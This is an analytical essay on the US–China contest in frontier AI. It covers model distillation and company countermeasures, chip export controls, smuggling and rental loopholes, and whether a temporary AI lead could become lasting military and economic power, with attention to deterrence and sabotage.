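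Published papers and departing employees spread methods rather than finished models. A paper can spare a follower all the failed experiments that came before the successful one, and an experienced engineer also knows many small improvements that no one has written up. It is difficult to estimate how many months either saves a follower. Even an announcement without details helps, since competitors learn from it that a goal is achievable and worth funding.

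Chinese researchers can also use American models as assistants, as in Anthropic's bad scenario for 2028, but this matters less as Chinese models improve. Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 on a test of writing kernels, the low-level code that makes AI experiments run efficiently on chips, so a Chinese laboratory no longer needs an American model for at least that part of the work.

### Countermeasures in 2026

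American companies have done more than the government to stop distillation. In February, Anthropic described software that detects suspicious request patterns, stricter identity checks for the types of account most often abused, and evidence-sharing with other AI companies. Its later measures also affected legitimate customers. Fable 5 had hidden safeguards that changed its answers to some requests about developing frontier models. In June, Anthropic apologised for this and began telling users when it passed a suspected distillation request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to WinBuzzer (2026). Opus 4.8 had been the company's flagship until that month, so a copier redirected to it would still get answers from a very good model.

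Anthropic has since restricted customers' ability to edit the context around Claude's recorded reasoning. A program that uses Claude normally resends the earlier conversation with each new request, and it could alter that conversation before sending it. Anthropic says such alterations have legitimate uses but are also a common technique in large-scale distillation. The restriction applies to all customers on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only to new accounts on several slightly older models.

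The White House science office issued a memo on distillation, and by May the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill. Anthropic wants a clear legal ban, and it wants the government to make it easier for companies to share information about distillation attacks. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, notes that as of October the government had no comprehensive policy on distillation and had not put the Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over the allegations. In November, as the companies' safeguards improved and the Commerce Department restricted rented chips, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described Chinese developers as suddenly under pressure from both sides.

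### Will there be less to copy?

Critics of Anthropic's argument can point out that copying the leader's advances costs a follower much less than the leader spent, and Anthropic agrees that distillation takes a fraction of the time and cost. In the simple copying model, the lead in time is inversely proportional to the rate of copying. If today's lead is about five months and the two countries' relative research speed does not change, extending the lead to 12 months requires cutting the rate of copying by nearly 60%, and extending it to 24 months requires cutting it by nearly 80%. Blocking distillation alone would achieve either cut only if distillation accounts for most of the copying, which nobody has shown.

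The best reply is that the leader can keep its best models and methods secret. No one can distil a model through customer accounts if it has no customers, and a company doesn't have to publish the methods its AI discovers. This secrecy does lengthen the lead, but holding every model back for four months only delays copying by about four months. Holding models back adds more to the lead each year only if the company holds each new model back for longer than the last. It is also expensive, because sales of the best models help pay for the chips that the next ones need.

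Automated research should reduce leaks through employees, because fewer of them would need to know how each improvement works. But it would also make models more worth stealing. Today a stolen model is mainly a product that becomes outdated within months. If models could do most AI research themselves, a thief could also use a stolen one to rediscover the owner's methods and look for new ones, as far as the thief's supply of chips allowed.

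## Whether chip export controls can create and hold the lead

Chinese developers need chips to use whatever they copy from American companies. Chips are also the input Washington can most easily withhold, which is the fifth premise of Anthropic's argument. By every estimate, China has far fewer chips than the US. It is less certain how many months of lead this gives the US, and Amodei himself expects the controls to work for only a few years.

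### How a shortage of chips becomes a delay

Suppose an American company has 1.1 million chips and a Chinese one has 100,000, the 11-fold ratio that Anthropic cites for the two countries. If both use 40% of their chips to train their next big model, a training run that takes the American company three months would take the Chinese company 33 months. The Chinese company would instead train a smaller model, or take chips from experiments, which would slow its later models, or from customers, whose payments help fund those models.

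The resulting delay is well under 33 months, because the follower's chips and methods keep improving. If methods become four times as efficient each year, as Amodei guessed, and computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold, the effective compute behind the best models grows roughly 13-fold a year. A follower with equally good methods but *R* times fewer chips then reaches the leader's present level after

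12 × log(*R*) / log(13) months

If China has 11 times fewer chips, the delay is about 11 months, and if it has 25 times fewer, the delay is 15 months. Each halving of China's chips adds only about three months.

This calculation assumes that China gets every American method immediately. If China copied nothing and had to find its methods with its own chips, an 11-fold disadvantage would put it about two years behind. The limits of 11 and 24 months almost match Anthropic's target for 2028, so the target is realistic if the US can keep an 11-fold advantage. The present lead of three to eight months suggests that the US does not have that advantage yet, or that Chinese developers get much more than methods from distillation.

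### The rules from October 2022 to December 2026

The Commerce Department introduced the controls in October 2022. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical history, traces them to two ideas. The first, "compute governance", came from AI safety researchers, who saw hardware as a part of AI that governments could restrict. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, helped write a 2018 report on AI misuse that stressed compute. The second was to find "choke points", technologies that a rival needs and cannot easily replace. The researchers had worried about misuse by anyone, but by late 2022 the policy was aimed mainly at China.

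For the next few years Nvidia sold China chips that stayed within the limits, which Washington kept lowering. The 2022 rules barred the H100, Nvidia's best chip at the time, but allowed the weaker H800 until October 2023. Nvidia then sold the H20, which is poor at training models but good at running them. Amodei wanted the US to ban it too. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again that July. It also withdrew the AI Diffusion Framework, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had issued in its last weeks to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through other countries.

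The next dispute was over the H200, a much more powerful chip. On 2 December 2025 Chhabra urged senators to keep it out of China. Within a week President Trump announced that he would allow sales to approved customers. The Commerce Department now decides on H200 licences case by case, while Blackwell chips, which are one generation newer, still cannot be sold to China.

In January 2025 Amodei wrote that the outcome depended on whether China got "millions of chips". Licence records made public on 19 November in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) show that companies have asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China. The Commerce Department has since approved more than 879,000, some of them for Alibaba and Tencent. Approved chips are not necessarily delivered, however. Nvidia has stopped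 selling licensed H200s, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, although it still earned $2.4 billion in China last quarter from less advanced chips.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against renting chips to Chinese AI companies. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips that will go into data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026) welcomed the rule as closing a gap that China had used for years.

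Congress wants to put stricter limits into law. In July Senator Jim Banks got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported. Two days later Beijing denounced that bill and two others as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Faisal describes the three as they stood on 4 December:

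- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access to advanced chips overseas and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would tell the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chip-making machines from companies such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and would give allied governments 150 days to align their own rules. Negotiators have softened it, so that companies would need US permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing a ban.

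None of the three bills is law yet. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed to attach them to the defence bill. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, and the president has to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but in 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar chip measure removed from that year's bill. Amodei called MATCH and OVERWATCH "a good first step" in June.

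A scandal has helped build support for the bills. According to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026), the House speaker saw a growing consensus for limits in November, after allegations about Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Huang says he did not believe she was a spy and that he gave her no confidential information. Because support for the bills depends partly on this scandal, it may not last as long as the controls would need to.

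### How far behind China is in chips

Anthropic's best-known figures are forecasts that Huawei will produce 4% of Nvidia's aggregate compute in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic takes them from an analysis of the two companies' product plans. They exclude other Chinese chipmakers and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Huawei's output could also grow while its percentage falls. If Nvidia's production tripled in a year, a drop from 4% to 2% would mean that Huawei's had grown by half.

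Chhabra had described a much larger gap to the Senate in December 2025. He said that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best and that companies probably made about 100 times as many of them. That would put American output at about 400 times China's, whereas the 4% figure implies 25 times. Chhabra was counting all American-designed chips, but that is unlikely to explain a 16-fold difference. His figures came from June 2025 testimony by two officials of the Commerce Department, which enforces the controls. Both estimates put China far behind, but they differ too much for anyone to calculate a lead from them to the nearest month.

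The 11-fold figure comes from a study of the compute that each country's AI companies could use, which is what matters for the lead. It is probably lower than the 25-fold figure because Chinese companies also use imported chips. But the study assumes stricter controls, so the US advantage at the time of Anthropic's May paper must have been smaller than 11-fold.

Anthropic also cites leaders of top Chinese AI companies, who have named compute as a main constraint and blamed the export controls for it. One executive at a large Chinese cloud company described the impact of supplying restricted American chips as "huge, really huge". These executives want to buy the chips, so they have a reason to stress the shortage. But their statements are more believable because they contradict Chinese officials and state media, who call the controls futile.

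The most specific evidence comes from unnamed sources who told the Business Times in November that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to overseas chips. With a release every six months, a developer's newest model is three months old on average. With one release a year, it is six months old on average, so the slower schedule alone would put Moonshot another three months behind.

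If each release also brought no more progress than before, Moonshot's pace would halve. For that to happen, a company would have to lose 90% of its compute if research speed is proportional to compute to the power 0.3, or 75% if the exponent is 0.5. So either Moonshot runs mostly on rented chips, or its progress depends on compute more strongly than these exponents imply. Either would strengthen the case for the November rule, but the forecast comes from anonymous sources, and Moonshot's actual releases in 2027 will be better evidence.

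### What DeepSeek's efficiency showed

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models led many people to conclude in early 2025 that the controls had failed, or had even pushed Chinese engineers to find better methods. Amodei argued that V3 was, at best, on the existing cost trend. In his view, it came close to American models that were seven to ten months older, but was still worse than them by about a factor of two in compute. The cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling roughly fourfold a year, so a model of V3's quality, trained a year after the American ones, should have cost about 8 times less (4 × 2). Eight times V3's reported $6 million is $48 million, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. For Amodei, the only surprise was that a Chinese company had been the first to achieve the expected cost reduction.

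He also denied that scarcity had made DeepSeek inventive, guessing that its reported 50,000 chips were within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had. This is a good answer to people who say that V3 proved the controls useless, but it also means that by late 2024 the controls had not yet opened a large gap between DeepSeek and its American rivals.

Critics can fairly complain that Anthropic has an explanation for every result, because it credits the controls when Chinese models fall behind and blames loopholes and distillation when they keep up. It notes, for example, that US officials and journalists say DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips. The restrictions of November 2026 make the claim about loopholes easier to test. If they do cut Chinese developers off from rented chips, and those developers are still only about half a year behind in 2028, then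 something other than loopholes in the chip rules kept them close.

### Would selling chips keep China dependent?

Another objection is that export controls make China build its own chips sooner. Anthropic replies that Beijing was already trying to build them. Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 plan and its national chip fund years before the controls. Chhabra adds that the Communist Party's "dual circulation" strategy aims to end China's dependence on foreign supplies while making other countries depend on Chinese ones. The cloud executive who called the impact of American chips "huge" also dismissed the worry that importing them would slow China's efforts to supply itself.

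These replies show that China wants its own chips whatever America does, but a chip industry also needs customers who will buy early products and help to fix them. Chinese AI companies that can buy Nvidia chips have little reason to do that for Huawei, so the chip ban probably speeds up China's industry somewhat. The limits on equipment slow it down. Even if Huawei has plenty of customers, Chinese factories struggle to make advanced chips in quantity without EUV machines, and they cannot yet make high-bandwidth memory at scale. If the forecasts of Huawei's output are roughly right, the equipment limits have had the larger effect so far.

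Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made the case for selling chips to China in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He argued that the US is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. David Sacks, as President Trump's adviser on AI, warned that a complete ban would give the Chinese market to Huawei. On this view, engineers who write their software for Nvidia's chips will find it hard to switch, and Nvidia can spend the revenue on designing better chips.

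Huang also told the senators that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. He thus accepts a large part of Anthropic's argument, that the US should keep an advantage in compute, but he leaves the size of that advantage open. The US could sell China millions of chips and still have twice as many. By the formula above, a drop from an 11-fold to a twofold advantage would cut the lead by about eight months.

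Chhabra answered that the only "addiction" Beijing will accept is other countries' addiction to Chinese technology. He expects China to use American chips until its own are ready, then push American suppliers out of foreign markets, as he says it did with 5G networks. In January 2026, first at Davos and then in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei compared chip sales to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings.

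The remark drew attention partly because Nvidia had agreed two months earlier to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Some people who agree with Amodei about the controls dislike how he argues for them. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, backs the controls but thinks "an aggressively adversarial framing" is unlikely to lead to good outcomes.

The comparison works as an answer to the argument about market share, because a seller's profit has no bearing on what the buyer can do with the goods. It is much weaker as a description of chips, because a missile has one use, while Chinese companies use chips for everything from shopping to medicine. The Cairo Review stresses that civilian companies with few or no links to the armed forces develop China's best models. Anthropic counters that the Chinese military is already buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate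 swarms of unmanned vehicles. Both can be true, since an army can use a model that was developed for other purposes.

Much of this dispute depends on when powerful AI will arrive. Selling Nvidia's chips to China would give Chinese developers more compute at once. US influence from Chinese dependence on American technology would build slowly, over a decade or more of Chinese engineers writing software for those chips. Someone who expects powerful AI by 2028 has little reason to trade chips now for influence in 2035. The trade would look considerably better if powerful AI were 15 years away, although Amodei has said that he would oppose it even then.

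### Smuggled and rented chips

In January 2025 Amodei conceded that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade, but he thought $10 billion would be hard to hide and a million chips hard to move. Federal prosecutors later charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. At roughly $20,000 a chip, the price implied by Amodei's figures for DeepSeek, those servers would contain at most 125,000 chips. This one alleged scheme could therefore have supplied more than twice DeepSeek's reported stock, but far fewer than millions of chips.

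In May 2025 Nvidia dismissed Anthropic's accounts of chip smuggling as "tall tales". But on 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules and had not sold restricted chips to anyone it believed was diverting them. Nvidia now has software that can help detect diverted chips, but Huang said no company could stop smuggling alone.

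Export controls can work even if some chips are smuggled. If smuggling raised China's total compute by 10%, the US lead would shrink by about two weeks, according to the formula. Smugglers would have to double China's compute to shorten the lead by three months. But national totals can mislead, because the lead depends on the best Chinese developer. Smuggling a hundred thousand chips to one company could greatly improve its prospects while hardly changing China's total.

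Renting chips was probably the larger leak, and it was legal until November. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Scott naming Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand as places where Chinese developers use such chips remotely.

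Renting chips to Chinese companies has one advantage for the US over selling them, because the US government can cut off access to a rented chip in Malaysia but not to a chip in Shenzhen. If Moonshot's forecast is right, losing that access would hurt within months, whereas a ban on new sales leaves China with every chip it has already bought. Rented chips therefore created some of the dependence that Huang and Sacks wanted, and this gave the US leverage, although Chinese companies would still keep the models they had already trained.

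Whether the controls can hold a US lead now depends on enforcement. *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) lists the countries as Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and questions both that choice and the government's capacity to enforce the controls. *Bessent on AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying of the curbs, "We just need them enforced". It also cites a New York Times report linking the family firm of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department issues the licences, to a Malaysian data centre that may serve Tencent. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) accuse Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes while claiming to want to win the AI race.

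### Whose interests the controls serve

Anthropic sells AI models and campaigns for rules that hold back its Chinese competitors, so critics suspect its motives. In June 2025 Huang complained that Amodei thought AI was so dangerous that only Anthropic should build it. That October Sacks accused the company of "regulatory capture", meaning that it was frightening officials into writing rules that suited it. Both men had AI regulation in mind at least as much as chips.

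The fullest version of the charge about China appeared in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), which the Communist Party newspaper Global Times published two days after Amodei's September essay. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that cheap Chinese open-weight models were challenging Anthropic's business, and that Amodei wanted to protect its competitive advantage. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, argued that once people believe AI will decide the fate of nations, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises both its political weight and its valuation. The article also quoted American critics, including the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who accused Amodei of trying to stop open source and concentrate power in Anthropic.

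Anthropic stands to gain from export controls. With fewer chips, Chinese developers would offer weaker rivals to Claude and have less capacity to serve customers abroad. Chips that Nvidia cannot sell in China also go to other buyers, and Anthropic is a very large buyer of compute. Investors may pay more for shares in a company they think matters to national security.

Anthropic's position also has disadvantages for the company. Amodei has put the revenue lost by refusing Chinese-owned customers at several hundred million dollars, which is significant but small compared with the $33 billion Anthropic took in during the first nine months of 2026. The company has also quarrelled publicly with Nvidia, its supplier and investor, and with officials who can harm it far more than a Chinese competitor can.

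The timing counts somewhat in Amodei's favour. He proposed limiting adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment in October 2024, three months before DeepSeek's R1 made Chinese models look like serious competition. This is only weak evidence against a commercial motive, because a businessman who foresaw that competition might have done the same. In any case, almost everyone in the dispute has an interest in the outcome, so dismissing people on those grounds would leave few to listen to. At $20,000 each, the 3.4 million chips in the licence requests would bring Nvidia and AMD $68 billion, and the Global Times belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, which wants China to have access to the chips.

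Anthropic's financial interest in export controls is a good reason for caution about claims that outsiders can't check, though it isn't evidence about whether a shortage of chips slows Chinese research. Other analysts can estimate Huawei's output without relying on Anthropic, but they can't check how much Chinese models have gained from copying Claude, or the redacted evidence on how far AI has sped up Anthropic's research.

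Another of the paper's experts, the telecoms commentator Xiang Ligang, objected that Amodei wants to hold China back while admitting that slowing AI worldwide will require China's cooperation. Anthropic's May paper argues that Beijing is most likely to cooperate when the American lead is large, but nobody has yet been able to test that.

### A window of a few years

The most important limit on the controls is that, by Amodei's own estimate, they can slow China for only "a few years", until it makes its own chips. In the September essay, as the Global Times quotes it, he expected his proposed measures to widen America's lead significantly "over the next 3-5 years", which he called the period when AI matters most geopolitically. That period ends between 2029 and 2031.

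The US advantage in chips could well last longer. If Huawei's output were 2% of Nvidia's in 2027 and then doubled relative to Nvidia's every year, reversing the forecast trend, it would still not reach half of Nvidia's until 2032. But a Chinese breakthrough in lithography could end the advantage early, and AI could help bring one about. Anthropic expects advanced models to speed up chip development, and Chinese engineers have models only some months behind the American ones.

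Once China has enough chips, copying gradually shrinks the US lead. Suppose the controls have produced a 24-month lead by the time the two countries have equal compute. Without copying, the lead would stay at 24 months. If Chinese developers close 39% of the remaining gap each year by copying, it falls to about 15 months after one year and 9 months after two. If they close 63% a year, it falls to about 3 months after two years.

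So a durable lead requires the research loop to produce, within the window, an advantage that Chinese chips cannot undo. The loop might improve American chips as fast as China improves its own, which would keep the compute ratio high. Or it might move so much research from people to closed AI systems that little is left to copy. Anthropic hints at the first possibility but has not worked out either. Without such an advantage, the US lead would last about a year or two longer than the controls. That would be enough for Amodei's more modest argument, which is that the lead provides time to build AI carefully.

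Current forecasts put the automation of AI research in 2027 or 2028, inside the window but with little room for delay. OVERWATCH, a bill before Congress, would ban Blackwell sales for at least 18 months. If it became law this December, the ban could lapse in mid-2028, when Anthropic expects the lead to matter most. Chip sales determine how far ahead the US is during the window. Another bill, MATCH, gets less attention than the fight over Nvidia but may have a longer effect, because it covers chip-making machines, which largely determine when the window closes. The more slowly AI improves itself, the more Anthropic's argument depends on those machines.

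## Whether an AI lead becomes lasting power, and how China might respond

Even if the chip controls work and American developers stay one or two years ahead, Anthropic's argument still depends on its sixth premise, that this lead will turn into lasting military and economic power. It might not, either because armies and factories change more slowly than AI models do or because China acts before the US gains that power.

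### From better models to national power

In Amodei's account, powerful AI gives a country a vast expert workforce, which it can divide among weapons research, drone manufacture, intelligence and strategy. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he suggests that this workforce's research could make one country's drones far better than anyone else's, speed up their manufacture and harden them against electronic attack. The country might then have a swarm of millions of drones, with an AI model steering each one and a more powerful model coordinating them all. The same workforce could probably break into any computer system in the world and interpret the communications it found there. It could also advise leaders on diplomacy and war as a "virtual Bismarck", after the statesman who unified Germany. Amodei compares the contest between a country with such AI and one without it to a war between humans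 and mice.

In its May paper, Anthropic adds that advanced models should speed up research in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials. A lead in AI would then extend to many of the other technologies that matter to national security.

In June 2026, Amodei compared a three-year lag in AI to the gap between medieval swordsmen and Second World War Marines, which is more than four centuries. To open such a gap in three years, military technology would have to advance about 150 times as fast as it did historically. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei forecasts roughly a tenfold speed-up in biology, with 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. If weapons research also went ten times as fast, the leader would make 30 years of progress in three years while a follower without powerful AI made three, leaving a gap of 27 years. At the same rate, Anthropic's target lead of 12 to 24 months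 would produce a gap of 9 to 18 years, and the present lead of three to eight months would produce a gap of two to six years.

A technology gap of 20 years can still decide a battle. The coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 faced an army with mostly older Soviet equipment, and fewer than 150 Americans died in combat. But the US later failed to get its way in Afghanistan against opponents who were much further behind. A decisive strategic advantage means being able to impose one's will, which is harder than winning battles.

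The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized that term in *Superintelligence* (2014), where it means an advantage large enough for complete world domination. He thought the leading project's chance of getting one would depend largely on the length of the "takeoff", the rise from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. If takeoff lasts days and the projects are months apart, the leader finishes before anyone else starts, but if it lasts decades, several projects go through it at the same time. Anthropic's target falls between these cases. If takeoff took a year, a follower five months behind would be more than halfway through when the leader finished, while a follower 24 months behind would not have begun.

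Even a monopoly on a powerful technology may not give a country lasting power. The US was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948. The US had few bombs then, and its leaders were unwilling to use them to force a settlement. A lead in AI would have the same limits, because a country would still have to build the weapons and its government would have to be willing to use them.

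### Would nuclear weapons still deter the leader?

A country with nuclear weapons can threaten to use them if a drone army invades, so a rival with better AI might win every lesser contest and still be unable to conquer it. Amodei isn't confident that this protection would last. He suggests that powerful AI might find nuclear missile submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or mount a cyberattack on the satellites that detect launches. An aggressor could also take over a country gradually, through surveillance and propaganda, so that there is never a clear moment for a nuclear response. Or it could invade with drones anyway, betting that the government wouldn't start a nuclear war over them. Amodei allows that none of this may be feasible, but he thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that.

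Some of these methods would have to work almost perfectly. Suppose a country hides 100 missile launchers on lorries and submarines, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the chance for each launcher is 95%, the chance of destroying them all falls below 1%. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025) that even very advanced AI would face serious practical obstacles to a strike that prevented any retaliation. But the outcomes would not be independent if one cyberattack could disable the command system for every launcher. Amodei's examples of cyberattack and manipulation are therefore more worrying than the search for submarines.

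He is writing about a threat to democracies and wants them to make their deterrents more secure. But if the US gets the lead that Anthropic wants, the same reasoning applies to China's nuclear forces, which are much smaller than America's. Chinese commanders could fear that American AI can find their missiles without having proof of it. Geist and Lohn (2018), in the RAND Corporation's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, warned that AI could undermine stability merely by making a government fear for its ability to retaliate. Such a government might build more warheads, or prepare to launch them at the first sign of an attack. Either response would make the country leading in AI less safe, even if its AI could not do what the other side feared.

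### Inventing a technology and using it

Many scholars doubt that the country with the best version of a technology gains the most from it. Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) studied the industrial revolutions and found that general-purpose technologies, such as machine tools and computers, changed the balance of economic power over decades, as countries spread them across many industries. By his account, the US overtook Britain partly because it trained enough ordinary engineers to use new machinery widely. Japan led the world in several branches of electronics in the 1980s but did not overtake the US, which spread computers more widely through its economy.

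Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) apply similar reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect developing useful products, and then adopting them, to take much longer than improving the models. Factory owners needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, a lead of 12 to 24 months in models would run out long before most of the economy had used it.

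This view doesn't automatically favour China. In a 2023 paper, Ding argued that observers overrated China's technological power because China was better at producing innovations than at spreading them. But China has great advantages in whatever requires factories and electricity. It generates more than twice as much power as the US and in 2024 installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots. Amodei himself argued in January 2025 that if China's AI equalled that of the US, its industrial base could give it a commanding lead. If so, that base should also partly make up for somewhat worse AI.

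In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026), who writes about AI and education, points out that different countries could lead in cyber defence, robotics, scientific discovery and adoption. He thinks an advantage matters strategically only if it changes what one side can do to the other, for example by letting one country's AI attack weapons and infrastructure in ways the other could neither detect nor repair. The advantage would also have to work outside benchmarks, beat the other side's countermeasures and outlast the next model release. To build a drone force, a country needs minerals, components, factories and trained units as well as AI. He accepts that the US needs strong AI for its defence but calls Amodei's step from a Chinese lead to Chinese military domination an "incomplete link chain".

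Anthropic anticipates part of this objection. It divides the contest into four fronts: the intelligence of models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and resilience, meaning political stability during the economic change. It ranks intelligence first because better models also attract more users. But it concedes that China could make up for less intelligent models by adopting AI faster and selling it cheaply. In its bad scenario for 2028, this happens with Chinese models only a few months behind. By Anthropic's account, a lead of today's size is therefore not enough to secure the balance of power.

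Anthropic answers the claim that diffusion is slow by arguing that military abilities "will not diffuse slowly". When a model gets better at autonomous targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating a swarm, Anthropic expects the government that controls it to field the new ability in "weeks, not years". Amodei is more cautious about society as a whole, saying in a footnote to his January essay that many of powerful AI's consequences may arrive a few years later than the technology.

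The two statements are compatible if the speed depends on what has to change. Software that finds flaws in other software can be used as soon as it is ready. Better software for coordinating swarms can be installed on drones an army already owns, though commanders may want months of testing before they trust it. A new kind of drone requires factories, and a new strategy requires officers who will follow it. A one-year lead would therefore matter most in cyber operations, and much less in anything that requires new hardware.

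Some gains from a temporary cyber lead would also last. Anthropic reports that the developers of the Firefox browser used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. Those bugs will stay fixed after rivals have equally good models. An attacker could use such a lead to hide in foreign networks, where it might remain for years. Anthropic imagines China having Mythos first and using it against American infrastructure. These effects could last even if the lead never grew, although they fall far short of domination.

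### Why a lasting lead invites action against it

If China's leaders expect an American lead to fade, they can wait. If they expect it to become permanent, waiting is the worst thing they can do. Suppose American dominance would cost China an amount *h* in every year it lasted, and would last *T* years. China could try to prevent it by an action that costs *K* in retaliation, lost trade and risk of war, and that succeeds with probability *p*. Ignoring any discount for later years, the action is worthwhile if

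*p* × *h* × *T* > *K*

Suppose *h* is 10 and *K* is 50. If dominance would last two years, even an action certain to succeed would save China only 20, which is less than *K*, so it would not act. If dominance would last 40 years, an action with a one-in-four chance of success would save China 100 on average, twice *K*. The lead is the same size in both cases but is expected to last longer in the second.

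An American lead therefore alarms Beijing for the same reason it appeals to Washington. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the AI projects. He writes that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window". Taiwan is an obvious target because TSMC makes most of the advanced chips there. Chinese companies use these chips too, but the better the export controls work, the less China loses if the factories stop.

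Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) think threats of this kind could keep the peace. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* describes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which any country that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals could start by spying, move on to covert and then open cyberattacks on training runs, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. They argue that this deterrent already exists because data centres are vulnerable. They want governments to make it more stable by telling one another what would provoke an attack, and by building data centres far from cities. If they are right, the US could hold a moderate lead, but China would not let it grow into a decisive one.

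The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither nuclear power will attack because the other would destroy it in return. RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) questioned that comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. A country retaliates after a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, but it would have to sabotage a rival's AI project before the project succeeded, in response to progress it might not see. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) focuses on the risk that a country could miss a rival's real breakthrough or attack because of one that never happened.

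Self-improving AI makes it especially hard for China to choose when to respond. Companies are already using AI to speed up their research, and there is no obvious point at which a permissible lead becomes a bid for dominance. METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to estimate how much the company's progress had accelerated, and a foreign intelligence service would have far less information.

Sabotage may not achieve enough either. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, and Iran soon replaced them. In the example above, a one-year delay would spare China a loss of only 10, while the attack would cause it a loss of 50, so sabotage would make sense only if China used the year to catch up or could repeat the attack. An AI company can copy its weights and code to several sites, so bombing one data centre would destroy chips but not the knowledge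 of how to use them. China's leaders might still attack out of fear, either without doing this calculation or using much more pessimistic numbers.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) draw a different conclusion from the same danger, arguing that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. If the first country to get it would gain a decisive military advantage, its rivals have a strong reason to stop it by force. Racing also raises the risks of losing control of the AI and of weakening democracy at home. They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint even to winning, and races only because it fears that the other will. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

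Which dilemma applies depends on what governments believe. For example, if a safe victory is worth 10, mutual restraint 6, and a victory that ends in war or loss of control 0, a government that puts the chance of a safe victory at 50% prefers restraint, because racing has an expected value of only 5. A government that puts the chance at 80% prefers to race, because the expected value rises to 8. Katzke and Futerman may be right about the risks, but their conclusion about cooperation holds only if officials in both countries agree with them and each side can check what the other is doing.

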